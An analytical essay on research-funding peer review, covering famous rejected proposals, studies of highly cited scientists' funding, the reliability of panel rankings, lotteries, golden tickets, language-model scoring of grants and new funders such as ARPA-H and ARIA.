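When Capecchi asked NIH in 1980 to fund his attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, he already had some evidence that it could work. *A Personal View of Gene Targeting*, his 1994 prize lecture, describes how he injected DNA into cell nuclei with very fine glass needles. The cells joined more than 100 copies of the DNA into one orderly chain. His laboratory showed that they did this by homologous recombination, in which a cell exchanges matching stretches of DNA. If cells would also exchange injected DNA for the matching sequence in their own chromosomes, he could change any gene he chose.

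The reviewers thought there was almost no chance that the injected DNA would pair with the matching sequence among about three billion base pairs. Capecchi had expected successes to be rare and had designed the experiment to detect them. He would put a defective copy of a gene into a cell's chromosome, then add a second copy with a different defect. Only a cell that combined the two correctly would have a working gene, and he could grow the cells in conditions that killed any cell without one.

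The reviewers were right that injected DNA rarely hits its target. Capecchi later found that it landed in a random place about 1,000 times for every time it hit the target. But about one in three injected cells took up working DNA, so a laboratory could expect one hit for about every 3,000 cells it injected, which is laborious but feasible. The reviewers seem to have confused a low chance of success in each cell with a low chance of success for the experiment.

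Capecchi writes in *Gene Targeting* that the reviewers rejected only "this part" of his NIH application, although a University of Utah profile presents NIH as having refused all of it. He put nearly all his effort into the rejected part, using the money NIH had awarded for the other two projects. He would have lost the grant without strong results within four years, according to an account quoted in Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* (2023). When he applied again in 1984, the critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice".

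NIH was supporting Capecchi before the disputed application. NIH RePORTER's *Targeting of Genes in the Mammalian Genome* lists December 1976 as the start of his gene-targeting grant. In *Statement from Jeremy M. Berg, Ph.D*, Berg (2007) wrote that one NIH institute had supported Capecchi and his fellow laureate Oliver Smithies with nearly $20 million since 1968.

In Capecchi's account, the panel made a mistake, and he is also the source for the wording of both critiques. He did not publish his evidence of recombination until 1982, so reviewers in 1980 had less reason to trust it than readers do now.

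### Lynn Margulis and the origin of cells

Margulis's case involves journals rather than funders. In the mid-1960s she argued that complex cells arose when simpler ones merged, and that mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. About 15 journals rejected her paper, and *Science* lost it, according to Times Higher Education's *Earth mother, microbe lover*. The *Journal of Theoretical Biology* published it in 1967.

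Margulis later gave two reasons for the rejections: the paper was flawed, and it was so new that nobody could evaluate it. The second reason is only partly right, because biologists had discussed symbiosis as a source of new forms of life early in the century, then dropped the idea. Margulis revived it and assembled the evidence, though she is often wrongly credited with inventing it.

Rejection was defensible in 1966. Strong support from genetic sequences came only in the following decade, and biologists never accepted another part of Margulis's theory, that the whip-like tails of some cells also began as bacteria. Her persistence later served her less well. Scoop's *Margulis* describes how, as a member of the National Academy of Sciences, she pushed two disputed papers into its journal over objections, one by Donald Williamson on evolutionary lineages and the other on Lyme disease. An editor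 who had learned from 1967 to trust her would have had no obvious way to know when to stop trusting her.

### Dennis Slamon and Leroy Hood

Slamon, a cancer researcher, linked the gene HER2 to an aggressive form of breast cancer and proposed targeting it with an antibody, which led to the drug Herceptin. According to the usual account, NIH refused to fund the project, and it survived only because a patient's grateful wife helped him get money from the cosmetics company Revlon. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who writes for Science-Based Medicine, says this account omits that other laboratories were having trouble replicating Slamon's results when he applied, and that NIH was funding his other projects. Gorski thinks the reviewers very likely knew about these problems with replication. If so, their caution was reasonable, even though Slamon turned out to be right.

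Hood proposed an automatic DNA sequencer in the early 1980s. He recalls that his applications got some of the worst scores NIH had ever given. Some reviewers called the machine impossible, and others said that graduate students could do the job more easily. He says he built it with private money, and it later made the Human Genome Project practical. The reviewers were wrong about feasibility, but their point about graduate students was more reasonable, because laboratories then sequenced short stretches of DNA and there was little demand yet for the amount of sequencing that would make the machine valuable.

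### What such cases can show

Even one well-documented case shows that a panel can reject important work for a bad reason, and comparing several suggests which reasons recur. The most common reason in these stories is that reviewers thought the project would not work. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for reform of research funding, has collected more examples. Patrick Brown's 1992 proposal for microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, got the worst score he had ever seen because reviewers thought it too ambitious. NIH told Craig Venter that his method for sequencing a whole bacterial genome would fail when he had nearly finished sequencing one with it. Most of these objections concern feasibility, so they fit a penalty for risk better than a penalty for novelty. They also fit the idea that panels use preliminary data as a filter, since Hood had no machine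 to show.

Reviewers rejected a few proposals because they doubted the projects' importance. In 2017, NIAID reviewers turned down a proposal for a vaccine against all coronaviruses because its significance "may not be high".

These cases cannot show how often panels reject proposals that would have proved important. Suppose a panel receives 1,000 unusual proposals and funds 100 of them. Ten of the funded projects prove important, and nine of the 900 rejected ones would have. The panel has chosen well, because important projects are ten times as common among the proposals it funded as among those it rejected. Yet it has rejected nine of the 19 important ones, and anyone who hears only about those nine will think it incompetent. A funder that could not tell those nine from the other rejected proposals would have to pay for all 900 to be sure of including them.

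Nobody knows the real figures for this calculation, partly because nobody tells stories about rejected ideas that would have failed. Gorski therefore calls the famous cases an example of confirmation bias and points out that most risky ideas fail. Successes that panels funded at the first attempt also attract little notice, though Francis Collins, then NIH's director, answered critics by noting that NIH-funded scientists had won 135 Nobel Prizes. That number has the same defect as the critics' stories because it doesn't account for what NIH turned down.

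The stories can also understate the loss. If only three of the nine scientists in the example found another way to do their work, the public would learn of only three of the nine mistakes. Important work that nobody proposed is even harder to detect. Franzoni and Veugelers cite studies in which academics produced more novel work and moved further from their earlier research after getting tenure, which suggests that some had held back ideas while their jobs were insecure.

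The Good Science Project proposes that independent researchers collect data on missed opportunities instead of relying on anecdotes. They would list notable projects that NIH had rejected, obtain the original proposals and reviews, and compare them with other proposals from the same period to see whether anything visible at the time set the missed opportunities apart. Such a study could find recurrent errors, but calculating the true error rate would still require knowing what the other rejected projects would have achieved.

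### Highly cited authors without NIH grants

Nicholson and Ioannidis tried to measure the problem in *Research Grants: Conform and Be Funded* (2012). They found 700 papers in the life and health sciences, published since 2001 with at least one author in the United States, that had each received 1,000 or more citations. From a random sample of 200, they identified 262 American first, last or sole authors who did not serve on NIH panels. Only 104 of them, or 40%, had NIH funding at the time. In a separate sample of 100 panel members, 83 had NIH funding, but NIH recruits panel members largely from its own grant holders.

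The study did not record who had applied, so the 40% figure does not measure how often applicants were rejected. Irizarry (2012), in *The NIH peer review system is still the best at identifying innovative*, asked how many of the authors had retired, moved to industry or were still postdocs. Irizarry, who served on an NIH panel, added that 40% might even be high when paylines were around 8 to 15%. That comparison is also unsound, since a payline applies to applications rather than people. Nicholson and Ioannidis cited a better benchmark, which was that between 24 and 37% of the researchers who applied to NIH from 2001 to 2011 won funding as principal investigators. By that standard, the highly cited authors did slightly better than ordinary applicants, even though some of them may never have applied. Among those with more than one of these papers, 13 of 19 were funded, compared with 91 of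 243 who had only one.

NIH replied that clinical trials, meta-analyses and treatment guidelines, which are often very highly cited, fall outside its remit. Stavropoulou, Somai and Ioannidis (2019), in *Most UK scientists who publish extremely highly-cited papers do not secure funding*, rejected this defence and argued that a public funder should not abandon the research that most directly guides treatment. Their criticism of NIH's priorities is fair, but declining work because it falls outside a panel's remit is different from being cautious about new ideas.

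Salzberg (2013), in *Does NIH fund innovative work?*, examined a random sample of 125 of the 700 papers. Of these, 63 were reviews and 17 were not in the life sciences. NIH had supported 34 of the remaining 45, or about 75%. Part of the gap between 40% and 75% comes from counting authors instead of papers. If every paper had a student as first author and a funded professor as last author, NIH would have supported all the papers but only half the authors. Salzberg goes too far in saying that the study required both authors to hold grants, because it counted each author separately.

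Stavropoulou and colleagues repeated the exercise in the UK and addressed one of Irizarry's objections by removing authors who had retired, emigrated or left academia. Of the 164 who remained, 36% led a grant from one of the country's three main health research funders at the time of the study, and 48% had done so at some time since 2006. The researchers still could not determine who had applied for funding.

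*Federal Funding and Citation Metrics of US Biomedical Researchers, 1996 to 2022* (Ioannidis, Hozo and Djulbegovic, 2022), a larger follow-up, examined 40,887 of the most cited biomedical scientists in the United States. The time window matters even more here. Federal health agencies had funded 63% of the scientists as principal investigators at some point since 1996, but only 14% in 2021–2022, when many were past their most active years. The share funded in 2021–2022 ranged from 29% in developmental biology to zero in legal and forensic medicine. None of these studies measured whether the researchers' proposals were novel or risky. Citation counts do not show this either, because a paper can receive 1,000 citations for describing a convenient method.

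### Rejected papers at medical journals

Peer review at journals is a near parallel with better data, because a rejected paper can be published elsewhere and its citations counted. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals about a decade earlier. The journals published 62 of them, and 757 of the rest appeared elsewhere. Papers that reviewers rated more highly generally received more citations, but the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers.

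That result sounds damning, but rejection was the usual fate of any manuscript. If the journals had picked their 62 at random from the 819 that eventually reached print, the chance of missing all of the top 14 would have been about:

(757 / 819)¹⁴ ≈ 0.33

Editors rejected 12 of the 15 most cited papers (80%) without sending them to reviewers, but they did the same at least once to 77% of all the manuscripts. This is better evidence that editors could not recognise the most influential papers than that they avoided them. The result is somewhat more surprising than these rates suggest, because publication in a famous journal probably attracts extra citations. Some rejections were based on a paper's subject rather than its merit. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *British Medical Journal*, said that a journal might decline an excellent biotechnology paper because its readers are clinicians.

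Evidence from more journals suggests that rejection usually signals lower impact. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Journals can be right about most rejected papers and still miss the few that matter most. Grant panels have a harder task because they must judge work not yet done. A rejected proposal also cannot simply go to another journal, as a rejected paper can.

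## Lotteries, single-reviewer overrides and programme managers

Panels reject many proposals that a different group of reviewers would have funded. If chance already decides many cases near the funding cutoff, a funder could use another method there without losing much accuracy, and might fund more of the ideas that panels tend to mark down. Some funders now draw lots among the close cases, let one reviewer overrule the rest, or leave the choice to a programme manager on their staff.

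### How unreliable rankings are near the payline

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated how often chance decided grants at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. They used the scores that 45 panels, each with 7 to 13 members, gave to 2,705 proposals in 2009. The council funded 620 of the proposals, or 23%.

To imitate a slightly different panel, they redrew each proposal's scores at random from those it had received, putting each score back before drawing the next. On a panel of seven, a lone critic's score would be missing from about a third of the redraws and would count more than once in others. Repeating the process gave a range of possible ranks for each proposal.

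Of the 620 funded proposals, 59% fell below the funding line in some redraws. Of all proposals, 255 (9%) won funding in every redraw, and 1,662 (61%) won it in none. The other 788 won funding in some redraws but not in others. The council had funded 365 of these and rejected 423.

The 59% includes grants that missed the funding line in only a few redraws, so it overstates the role of chance for some of them. But the panel members had all heard the same discussion, and Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to disagree more than the redraws did.

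An experiment with mock NIH panels supports that expectation. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, reviewers within a panel agreed much more (0.67), but different panels agreed no more than chance would produce (−0.05).

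Pier and colleagues later estimated that reviewers' agreement on 25 R01 proposals was exactly zero. But NIH had funded all 25, and *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that sampling only funded proposals could produce this result. When every proposal is good, reviewers have few real differences to agree about. Across the full range of applications to NIH and another American review body, reliability was above 0.6, which Erosheva and colleagues consider good. Reviewers therefore have trouble mainly with ranking the strong proposals.

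In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of this gap arises because the best scores lie close to the cut-off, so a small difference in opinion can change the decision.

More reviewers would help. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's score, the reliability of an average of *n* scores is:

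*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026) and found values of *r* between 0.18 and 0.29. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, rather than the three to five these funders typically used. Retraining harsh or generous reviewers would achieve little, because reviewers' stable habits accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

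### Drawing lots within a band of uncertainty

In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove the proposals they consider too weak. Some funders then choose the winners at random from all the remaining proposals. Others fund the best proposals outright and use the lottery only for those near the funding cutoff.

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed a way to decide which proposals belong in the draw. Their statistical model treats each score as the sum of four parts:

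score = overall average + quality of the proposal + leniency of the reviewer + random error

The model uses the scores to estimate the probability that any one proposal is better than any other. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better than it. If proposal A has a 40% chance of being worse than B and a 10% chance of being worse than C, its expected rank is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5.

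The model also gives each proposal a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. The funder sets a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. It funds proposals whose whole range is better than the line, rejects those whose whole range is worse, and draws lots among the rest.

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to five panels that had judged fellowships for junior researchers in 2020. The medicine panel could fund seven of the 14 proposals it discussed. The method would have funded five outright, rejected five, and chosen the last two winners by lottery from the remaining four. Three of the other four panels would have needed no draw. The foundation chose the 50% range for political reasons, to keep the draws small, and a wider range would put more proposals into the draw. When panels in the fellowship scheme could decide whether to use random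 selection, they did so for only 8 of 134 applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*.

A draw among close cases can remove a novelty penalty that arises when panels break ties, as seems to have happened at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. But it does not help a novel proposal that reviewers have already scored badly. Suppose 60% of conventional proposals and 45% of novel ones pass the quality check, and half of those that pass win the draw. The success rates are then 30% and 22.5%, so novel proposals are still a quarter less likely to win.

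### Lotteries in New Zealand and Britain

The Health Research Council of New Zealand tries to solve this problem by requiring proposals for its Explorer Grants to be novel before they can enter a lottery, as Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Applicants submit six pages without their names, and three panel members check whether the idea is viable and potentially transformative. A transformative idea could radically change what is known, is probably untested, and "is not a next step to current research or practice". The council then picks the winners at random from the proposals that pass.

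These rules give a reviewer no reason to prefer a safe proposal to a bold one, provided both are viable. Reviewers could still be cautious when they judge viability, but they only need to decide whether an idea might work, not rank it against others. Applicants who answered a survey favoured the lottery by about two to one. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Austrian Science Fund have also used random selection in schemes for unconventional ideas.

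The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, introduced a draw in 2022 for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000. Fellows of the academy check the quality of each application, and the roughly 60% that pass enter the draw. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applicant numbers rose by about 70%, to more than 1,100 in the latest round.

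| | Before the draw | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British share of applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British share of awards | 2% | 3% |
| Awards outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or to independent researchers | 85% | 87% |

Most of the change in who won came from a change in who applied. Asian researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications before and after the lottery was introduced. A fair draw gives everyone in it the same chance, so any lasting gap must come from the quality check.

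Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes and estimated that the draw brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, beyond any general trend. If the number of awards stayed the same, a 70% rise in applications would cut the average applicant's chance by about 40%. Applicants also bear most of the costs of a competition, about 85% in the Australian study, so a popular lottery can take up more of researchers' time even if it saves reviewers' time. However, rejection may be easier to take, as the academy's chief executive reported greater acceptance among unsuccessful applicants, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

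Thomas and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of applicants could bring more diverse ideas, but they measured the applicants' characteristics, not the novelty of their proposals. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to assess research that can take two years.

Winners and losers of the draw differ only by chance, so comparing their later work would show what the grant achieved. To find out whether the lottery supports more novel work than a panel would, the academy would also need to have a panel rank the same proposals and compare the panel's choices with the winners of the draw.

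### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017, and each reviewer gets one per round. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) proposes trials of golden tickets across the agency, Wang reports.

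Supporters argue that averaging scores leads funders to reject proposals that one reviewer strongly supports. On NIH's scale, where 1 is best, scores of 1, 5 and 5 average 3.67, far from any recent payline. In a Swiss competition, 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. Reviewers have only one ticket each, which gives them a reason to save it for an exceptional idea, though they could also use it on a friend's proposal. A ticket would not have rescued Capecchi's gene-targeting project, which the reviewers rejected unanimously.

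There is little evidence on whether golden tickets pick better projects. According to Wang, Bloch and colleagues' study of the Villum Experiment used interviews and surveys to examine how grantees perceived risk, and did not compare the scheme's results with those of other selection rules. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, found no link between disagreement and citations in 227 biomedical grants. But a funder had chosen those 227 from 2,063 applications, largely by average score, so the sample probably left out most proposals that only one reviewer strongly supported.

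### Wang's test on rejected papers

To avoid this problem, Wang used papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The sample contained 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, when reviewers could choose from only four scores. Each paper usually had three to five reviewers.

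Wang supposed that the conference had a few extra places each year and filled them with rejected papers chosen by different rules. Ranking by panel mean favours papers with the highest average scores, ranking by highest score uses only each paper's most favourable review, and ranking by variance favours papers that divided reviewers most. A rule for lone support imitates a golden ticket by using the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted to remove any linear relationship with the average score and the number of reviewers.

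The outcome was a paper's citation percentile among submissions from the same year, based on two years of citations. The table shows the average gain over a random draw when the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted that year.

| Rule | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Variance | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
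| Lone support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The panel mean therefore outperformed lone support by 7.75 points, with an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. The gap was larger in the other periods and citation windows Wang examined. The panel mean's advantage over the lottery was larger with fewer extra places, at 10.69 points when the places equalled 1% of accepted papers.

Part of the 7.75-point gap follows from how Wang defined lone support. The measure removes the influence of the average score, so the rule cannot favour papers that reviewers liked overall. A reviewer with a real ticket could choose those papers, and the rule based on the highest score did almost as well as the panel mean.

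Comparing papers with the same average score is a fairer test of whether a lone supporter's opinion adds information. Wang matched 698 pairs of papers by year, number of reviewers and average score. In each pair, one paper had at least one score high enough for acceptance and the other had none. The papers with a supporter ranked only 0.17 points higher, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. The advantage of the highest-score rule also disappeared after adjustment for the average. On this evidence, one reviewer's enthusiasm adds little information beyond the panel's average.

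Disagreement among reviewers in general may be slightly more informative than lone support. Ranking by variance beat ranking by lone support by 3.02 points, but did not clearly beat the lottery. Wang cites a study of the same conference by Xie and colleagues, which found that papers with more inconsistent reviews received more citations, even among rejected papers.

The results may not carry over to grants, whose reviewers judge plans rather than finished papers. Wang also used scores rather than real tickets, and a reviewer who can overrule the panel only once may rely on knowledge that a score doesn't capture. Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers.

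The choice of outcome is a bigger problem for judging golden tickets, because their purpose is to find rare breakthroughs. A percentile cannot exceed 100, so the most cited paper of the year counts for only five points more than one at the 95th percentile, even if it has a hundred times as many citations. If one rule picks ten papers at the 60th percentile, and another picks nine at the 50th and one at the 100th, the first has the better average, 60 against 55, but a funder looking for breakthroughs would prefer the second. Citations also don't show whether the chosen papers were novel.

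Based on Wang's results, funders can compare a golden ticket with the simple alternative of spending the same money on the proposals with the next-best average scores. NIH's heart institute did something similar when it received stimulus money after the 2008 financial crisis. Danthi and colleagues compared 165 R01 grants that had missed the payline with 458 that had met it, and found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar.

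### Programme managers' discretion

A programme manager can read the reviews and choose a proposal that the average score would exclude. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds energy technology for the US government, works this way. According to Wang's summary, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that the agency's programme directors tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed on more and proposals that reviewers described as creative. The projects the directors chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

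This is some of the best evidence that changing who decides can shift money toward unusual ideas. Reviewers' descriptions of creativity are also closer to a measure of novelty than anything in the British Academy trial or Wang's study. But the result does not show that the directors chose better than a panel would have. The study did not compare their choices with what other rules would have selected on the same budget, and short-term performance may miss the projects that justify taking risks. Directors can also consider why reviewers disagreed, so disagreement may be more useful to them than it was in Wang's ranking rules. NIH staff also seem to have chosen well when they funded a few poorly scored proposals.

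The NSF lets its staff make small exploratory grants for untested ideas without sending the proposals to outside reviewers. Such a grant can pay for the preliminary data that a panel would later demand, so it could help applicants who have no other money to test their ideas. But one programme manager makes the decision. If that manager worries about defending failures, they may be as cautious as a panel, and the applicant has nobody else to persuade.

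### Scoring proposals with language models

Some funders are considering language models as another way to reduce the work of review. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" already uses them to identify proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people check the rejections.

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,267 applications from 2023 to the ESRC and its counterpart for engineering and physical sciences. They gave each model the funder's criteria and two sections of the application, then averaged several scores, because a model can score the same text differently each time. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score. Its average correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Its correlation with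 panel members was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between the members themselves. It would pick the reviewers' preferred proposal from a pair 57 to 61% of the time.

These figures probably understate what current models can do. The funders required the team to work in a secure system without internet access, which limited the team to small and medium-sized models far less capable than the best ones of 2026. The models also lacked parts of the application that reviewers had read.

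A stronger model would not necessarily be less conservative. Thelwall and colleagues measured agreement with experts, not the novelty of the proposals or the results of the research. If reviewers mark novel proposals down, a model that matched them perfectly would do the same. The researchers suspect that people may be more open than models to proposals on emerging problems, such as a new virus.

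They suggest that models could perhaps replace random selection where funders now use it. That might improve average quality slightly, since even a weak correlation with expert scores is better than none. But a lottery gives novel and conventional proposals the same chance once they pass the quality check, and a model that had learned reviewers' preferences could bring the novelty penalty back. Funders could test for this by checking whether a model gives lower scores to the more novel proposal in pairs that experts consider equally good.

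## New science funders founded since 2020

Lotteries and golden tickets change how existing funders select proposals. Since 2020, donors and governments have also created new funders that leave out part of the usual grant system, such as the long wait for a decision, the project application, the review panel or the university laboratory. Most are too new to have shown whether they produce better science, and much of what they publish about themselves covers the money they have committed and the programmes they have launched.

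### Fast Grants: removing the delay

In March 2020 Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen worried that NIH was moving too slowly on Covid-19. They settled on an alternative, Fast Grants, in a five-minute call, according to Fortune (2023). Scientists could apply in half an hour and get an answer within two days, and grants started at $10,000 (Optimist Daily, 2020). By comparison, NIH advised applicants to start planning nine months before the deadline.

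A half-hour application leaves little room for preliminary data, so a fast fund might also help untested ideas, though urgent work is not necessarily novel or risky. One of Fast Grants' successes was SalivaDirect, a spit test for Covid-19 from Yale, whose developers could not get funding quickly enough from their own school of public health.

The founders of Fast Grants later surveyed recipients and reported in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) that 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by "a few months". These are grateful recipients' guesses about what would otherwise have happened. A comparison with rejected applicants would be more convincing, since some of them presumably found money elsewhere. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered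 results* credits some of the biggest bets with changing how Covid-19 is detected, tracked and treated, but it also covers only funded work.

NIH showed that a public agency can move quickly too. During the pandemic, it ran a temporary fast programme called RADx, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*.

### What the Fast Grants survey can show

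In the same survey, the founders asked 81 recipients to imagine having permanent funding at its current level, to spend as they liked. About 63 of them (78%) said they would change their research "a lot", the figure that Gross and Bergstrom cite. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from 69% to 87%.

The imagined money in the question is both permanent and unconstrained, so someone who answers "a lot" may want freedom from panels, or may only want to stop worrying about the next renewal. Respondents also don't have to act on their answers. A scientist who really had such money would still need publications and have students who need jobs. Scientists whom HHMI funded on terms close to these changed direction only modestly more than the comparison group did.

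Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, ran a better-designed survey. They offered a nationally representative sample of academics a hypothetical grant and varied its terms at random. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only among tenured professors, from which Myers and Tham infer that long grants and job security work best together. Longer and larger grants also made researchers less concerned with speed. Like the Fast Grants responses, these are stated intentions, but random variation isolates the effect of each term, which the Fast Grants question could not do. If the result is right, secure funding would encourage risk-taking least among untenured scientists, the group critics are most eager to free.

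### The Arc Institute: removing project applications

The Arc Institute, a university-affiliated biomedical research organisation in Palo Alto, has operated since 2021. Its scientists do not have to win support project by project. It also organises them into teams outside the usual academic structure, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes.

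Arc would be even harder to evaluate than HHMI, because it changes how the work is organised as well as how it is funded. If its scientists did unusually well, an outsider could not tell whether this was due to the freedom, the teams or the choice of scientists.

### ARPA-H and ARIA: replacing panels with programme managers

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) are new government agencies. Both copy DARPA, the US defence research agency, in letting individual managers make most decisions.

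| | ARPA-H | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 2022 | January 2023 |
| Initial commitment | $1 billion | £800 million |
| Recent money | $1.5 billion for fiscal year 2026 | £152 million spent in 2025–26 |
| Who decides | Programme managers, appointed for three to six years | Programme directors |
| How long support lasts | Several years, if teams meet milestones | Several years, with changes at any time |
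| If a project fails | The manager ends it and moves the money | The director stops or redirects it |

The founding details come from congressional analyst Gallo's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)*, techUK's *UK Government announces the creation of ARIA*, and Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. The rest comes from the agencies' own reports.

A manager at ARPA-H defines a health problem and sets measurable milestones. After the agency approves the programme, the manager chooses teams and decides at each milestone whether to keep paying them. ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) describes such agencies as "contrarian by nature". British law similarly allows ARIA to favour research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure.

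Managers can also plan across projects, which a panel that scores proposals one at a time cannot easily do. Suppose a manager backs three teams that are trying different solutions to the same problem, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If all three solutions depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance stays close to 30%. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that funders often can't tell how closely the prospects of different projects are linked.

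Milestones reduce the money spent on projects that fail. Suppose ten ideas would each cost £10 million to pursue in full, but the first £1 million spent on each shows whether it works. If two work, testing all ten and completing those two costs £28 million instead of £100 million. Franzoni and Veugelers caution that cheap early tests are the exception in the natural sciences, where much research needs expensive equipment and a lot of effort before it produces results. Milestones therefore suit risky projects that can fail early, but a sound project with no visible progress for five years would fare badly.

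Replacing a panel with a manager does not guarantee that a funder will take more risks either. Managers at ARPA-E, the energy agency, favoured proposals that divided reviewers. But an older NSF programme, which let staff fund high-risk work without outside review from 1990 to 2006, was underused. Franzoni and Veugelers cite an evaluation that found it highly successful at producing transformative science, yet its directors routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

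### What the two agencies have achieved

ARPA-H has launched more than two dozen programmes and reports some striking technical progress. One team has printed a full-sized heart structure in four hours and aims to print a working human heart in under an hour. Another has scored 66.7 million pairings of existing drugs and diseases, and its tools helped doctors find a treatment for a man with a rare disorder after everything else had failed. Researchers in a programme on eye transplants report regrowing a severed optic nerve with electrical stimulation, but they have not yet restored anyone's sight. ARPA-H chose these examples itself and lists no failures beside them, so they give little idea of how much risk it takes or how often its risky projects succeed.

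At the last count, ARPA-H had 27 programme managers against a target of 50, and it had committed 6.9% of its money within the first year against a target of 60%. Because the agency relies on these managers to start programmes, the shortage limits how many it can start. In *Strategic Workforce Planning Needed to Address Recruitment and Hiring Challenges at ARPA-H* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already attributed some of these shortfalls to the agency's lack of a workforce planning process. In May 2026, GAO still listed two of its recommendations as open.

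ARPA-H says it ends failing projects quickly, but a programme can also end because politicians have lost interest in it. ARPA-H closed three programmes in 2025, on hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging and preventive care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*. The law firm also describes a shift under the Trump administration from cancer and commercially unattractive problems toward chronic disease and AI. ARPA-H itself tells Congress that its managers design programmes to fit the administration's priorities, so managers who don't need a review panel's approval may still have to satisfy politicians.

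ARIA is growing faster from a smaller base. It spent £152.3 million in 2025–26, up from £30.7 million the year before, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). It had 15 programmes and £514.1 million in active research agreements. ARIA has changed course several times, including by redirecting parts of its Safeguarded AI programme and putting another £50 million into cheaper computing for AI. It spent about £32 million less than its authorised limit, and argues that a funder of risky research should not aim to spend its full allowance.

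ARIA's reported results are mostly early signs of activity. One partner has helped 86 scientists and engineers, who have started 26 companies and raised £7.5 million. A team building equipment for the Arctic produced a working battery prototype in three months, work that ARIA says could have taken up to four years under traditional funding. Neither example shows whether ARIA finds breakthroughs that a panel would have missed.

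The report also shows a weakness of relying on individuals rather than panels, which can usually replace an absent member. ARIA paused work on a programme about collective decision-making because its director was on extended leave.

### Focused research organisations and X-Labs: replacing the laboratory

Some useful scientific work suits neither a university laboratory nor a company. A map of every connection in a mouse brain, for example, might take dozens of engineers several years, produce few papers for each of them and have no immediate buyer. In 2020 Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the focused research organisation (FRO), an independent non-profit team that completes one such project and then closes, typically after three to seven years.

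The non-profit Convergent Research has launched ten focused research organizations (FROs) with hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. A Federation of American Scientists essay credits FROs with the largest map yet of which drugs bind to which targets, an atlas for removing carbon dioxide by making the ocean more alkaline, and a 27-fold cut in the cost of measuring proteins. The essay's author helped promote the original idea, so the list comes from an advocate. It suggests that FROs can finish large technical projects, but success in building tools and maps is little evidence of how the model would suit a scientist with an unorthodox hypothesis and no clear end product.

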